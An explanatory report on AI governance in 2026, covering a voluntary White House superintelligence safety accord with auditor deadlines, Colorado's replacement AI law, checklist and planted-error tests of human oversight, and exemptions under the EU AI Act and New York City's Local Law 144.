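The leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers, which each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

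The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only a start. In October, the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

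The Accord had no dates until December. Under the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will each form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is less firm, since the companies will only "aim" to have it meet by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

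Deadlines make even a voluntary promise easier to check. On 1 January, any journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The quality of the audit is harder to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and may start work a month before the standards they will use exist. If each company writes its own standards, one could require staff to respond to an alarm about an AI agent within five minutes and another by the next morning, and both could pass. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so an auditor who objects to a lenient standard risks losing a client.

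A listed company that falsely told investors an outside auditor had approved its controls would still risk a claim for misleading them. That gives companies a reason to describe their controls accurately, but not to make the controls strict.

### How voluntary texts gain legal force

A voluntary text can become binding when another document refers to it. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. A city that buys a system for deciding benefit claims could make compliance with MAP 3.5 a term of the contract and withhold payment if the supplier never assessed its oversight process. A bank could require a vendor to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to announce changes to its model in advance.

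A contract clause that requires a supplier to follow a framework makes the framework binding but no more precise. A supplier that promises to "follow the NIST framework" can still choose a high risk tolerance. A city buying an AI system would do better to specify a result, for example that trained staff must notice at least 15 of 20 planted errors in an acceptance test. Contracts also mainly protect the parties who sign them. If the city accepts poor oversight, a person whose claim is refused usually can't enforce the clause instead.

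Public claims about human oversight can also be enforced. If a lender tells customers that a person reviews every refusal, when a person reviews one in ten, it is deceiving them, and ordinary consumer law applies. This doesn't work against a lender that advertises only "human oversight", because the claim is too vague to be proven false.

A statute can also protect organisations that follow a voluntary text. Colorado's 2024 AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a set of facts that defeats a claim even if the accusation is true. A company accused of a violation could escape liability if it had discovered and cured the violation itself and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks. This is a strong incentive to adopt one, but judges would have had difficulty applying the defence, because NIST says its framework is not a checklist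 and it is unclear what complying with it means. The online lender that tolerated 190 wrongful refusals would have had a reasonable claim to the defence.

Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, so no court there had to decide the question. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers similar protection to companies that discover a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

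### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law was billed as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It regulated "high-risk" systems and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement while the case continued, according to LawFuel. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it with large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

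According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It focuses on notices, explanations and records, and applies if automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as one about a job, loan or home.

Colorado kept human review when it replaced its 2024 AI law, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* confirms. The old law would have let people appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Under the new one, a company has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain it and the technology's part in it, and to tell the person how to request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). People can also have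 wrong data corrected.

Colorado thus kept the oversight that begins with a complaint but dropped the requirements that would have made companies look for errors unprompted. If one in ten refused applicants asked for a review, and they were no more likely than the others to have a good case, the law would correct no more wrongful refusals than the online lender's random sample does, about 15 of 200. The real result should be better, because people who can see from the explanation that the lender recorded their income wrongly are more likely to ask. But nobody would notice from individual complaints that the system misjudges, say, everyone paid in cash.

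The enforcement provisions are mild. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and GLACIS, a company that sells compliance services, gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. This grace period is sensible for firms that misread a new law, but generous to firms that didn't try to comply. A company that spends eight seconds on each review can wait until somebody complains and then improve without paying a penalty.

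Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the law's disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organisations objected to the October draft rules and asked for stronger ones. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses need more time. The state had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this statement does not define such violations or bind the attorney general later.

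That complaint is fair, and it weakens the usual assumption that companies want vague rules and regulators want precise ones. Companies welcome discretion over how to design their own reviews but have good reason to dislike a prosecutor's discretion over whether to sue. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought xAI's case might delay the new law too. In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to take effect on 1 January, the same day as California's rules.

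### Checklists and experiments

Any penalty requires someone to establish that oversight was inadequate. Langer and colleagues describe two methods, which can be combined in many ways.

An auditor with a checklist asks, for example, whether anyone has told the overseers that they tend to trust AI output too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and resembles the audits companies already know. But the reviewer with eight seconds per file could pass on all three points. More items would help, such as a maximum shift length, but one could always add another skill or working condition. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit.

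The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as two ways of explaining a score, to see which helps overseers more. Such tests measure what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies before the results are reliable. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Nobody has settled whether an organisation would have to repeat the test whenever it updates the system or replaces an overseer.

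Both methods are hard to apply when there is no agreed right answer. A tester can count missed tumours, but definitions of fairness conflict, so an overseer who does well by one definition may fail by another. Langer and colleagues also fear that small businesses without a compliance department will be too unsure of their legal position to use AI.

One proposal is to use an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss some of the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, as with a hurried reviewer. It would be better to use experiments for systems that can do serious harm and checklists for the rest.

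Experiments also take much less work if they only have to identify very bad oversight. Suppose a supervisor doubts a lender's statement that its officer catches three in four wrongful refusals. The supervisor prepares files for 20 fictitious applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, and about 20 whom it rightly refuses, since an officer who approved everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. The supervisor slips the files into the officer's normal queue over several months, so the officer has no reason to be more careful than usual. Mistakes harm nobody, because the applicants don't exist. At 20 minutes a file, the officer spends about 13 hours on all 40.

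If an officer must catch nine of 20 planted wrongful refusals to pass, one who catches three in four on average would pass about 999 times in 1,000, and one who catches one in ten would almost never pass. Twenty files are far too few for finer distinctions. An officer who finds 15 of them could have a true catch rate between about 51 and 91 per cent, and even if the officer found 75 of 100, the range would be 65 to 83 per cent. Writing convincing files is the main expense, and the supervisor can only plant the kinds of error she has thought of. Still, a regulator who can prove that an officer misses nine errors in ten can win the case without a precise definition of "effective".

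### Human involvement as a way out

Organisations can most easily avoid an oversight requirement by falling outside its scope, and several laws let them do so by pointing to a human decision-maker. Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system used in an area listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision.

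| The system is meant to | Example from recruitment |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Put applications into a common format |
| Improve the result of work that a person has finished | Tidy the wording of a recruiter's written assessment |
| Detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Point out that a recruiter has become much stricter since the spring |
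| Prepare for an assessment | Translate foreign certificates |

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but the Act includes safeguards against abuse. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's work performance or reliability. A tool that scores applicants therefore can't use the exemption, even if a recruiter reads its output carefully. The provider must also document its reasoning before selling the system. An authority can demand that document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

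Colorado's new law has a similar exception. Proskauer reports that it excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The attorney general has asked for views on two thresholds, one low and one high, for how much a tool must contribute before it "materially influences" a decision. The October draft also contains a presumption of material influence, which the Chamber of Commerce wants narrowed. The presumption seems a good idea, because the company using the tool holds the records that would show whether its staff ever depart from the tool's advice.

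New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen without such limits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules interpret the quoted phrase narrowly, covering only employers that rely solely on the tool's score, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors has no duties under the law, and the employer itself judges how its recruiters treat the score.

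In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown. Each of the others may not have used such a tool, may have judged that its tool didn't count, or may have broken the law. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies to a given employer, and the title refers to this problem.

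Instead of relying on the employer's word, an experiment could test how much a score affects recruiters' decisions by hiding it from them for a random sample of applications. If recruiters reject 95 per cent of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 60 per cent when they don't, seeing the score changes the outcome for about 35 in every 100 of those applicants, whatever recruiters believe about their own discretion. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require such a test. It also doesn't require employers to record why they consider a tool exempt, although the EU requires providers to do so.

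The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies, but couldn't confirm them because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline didn't reach the department.

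Applicants who had received no notice could be expected to file few complaints. But the auditors' result also counts against the premise that outsiders can't see what organisations do, because the auditors could see a good deal at those 32 companies when they looked, even though the law was vague and easy to avoid. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, but the penalty for a first violation is at most $500, so the department would have had to check many more companies to make ignoring the law expensive.
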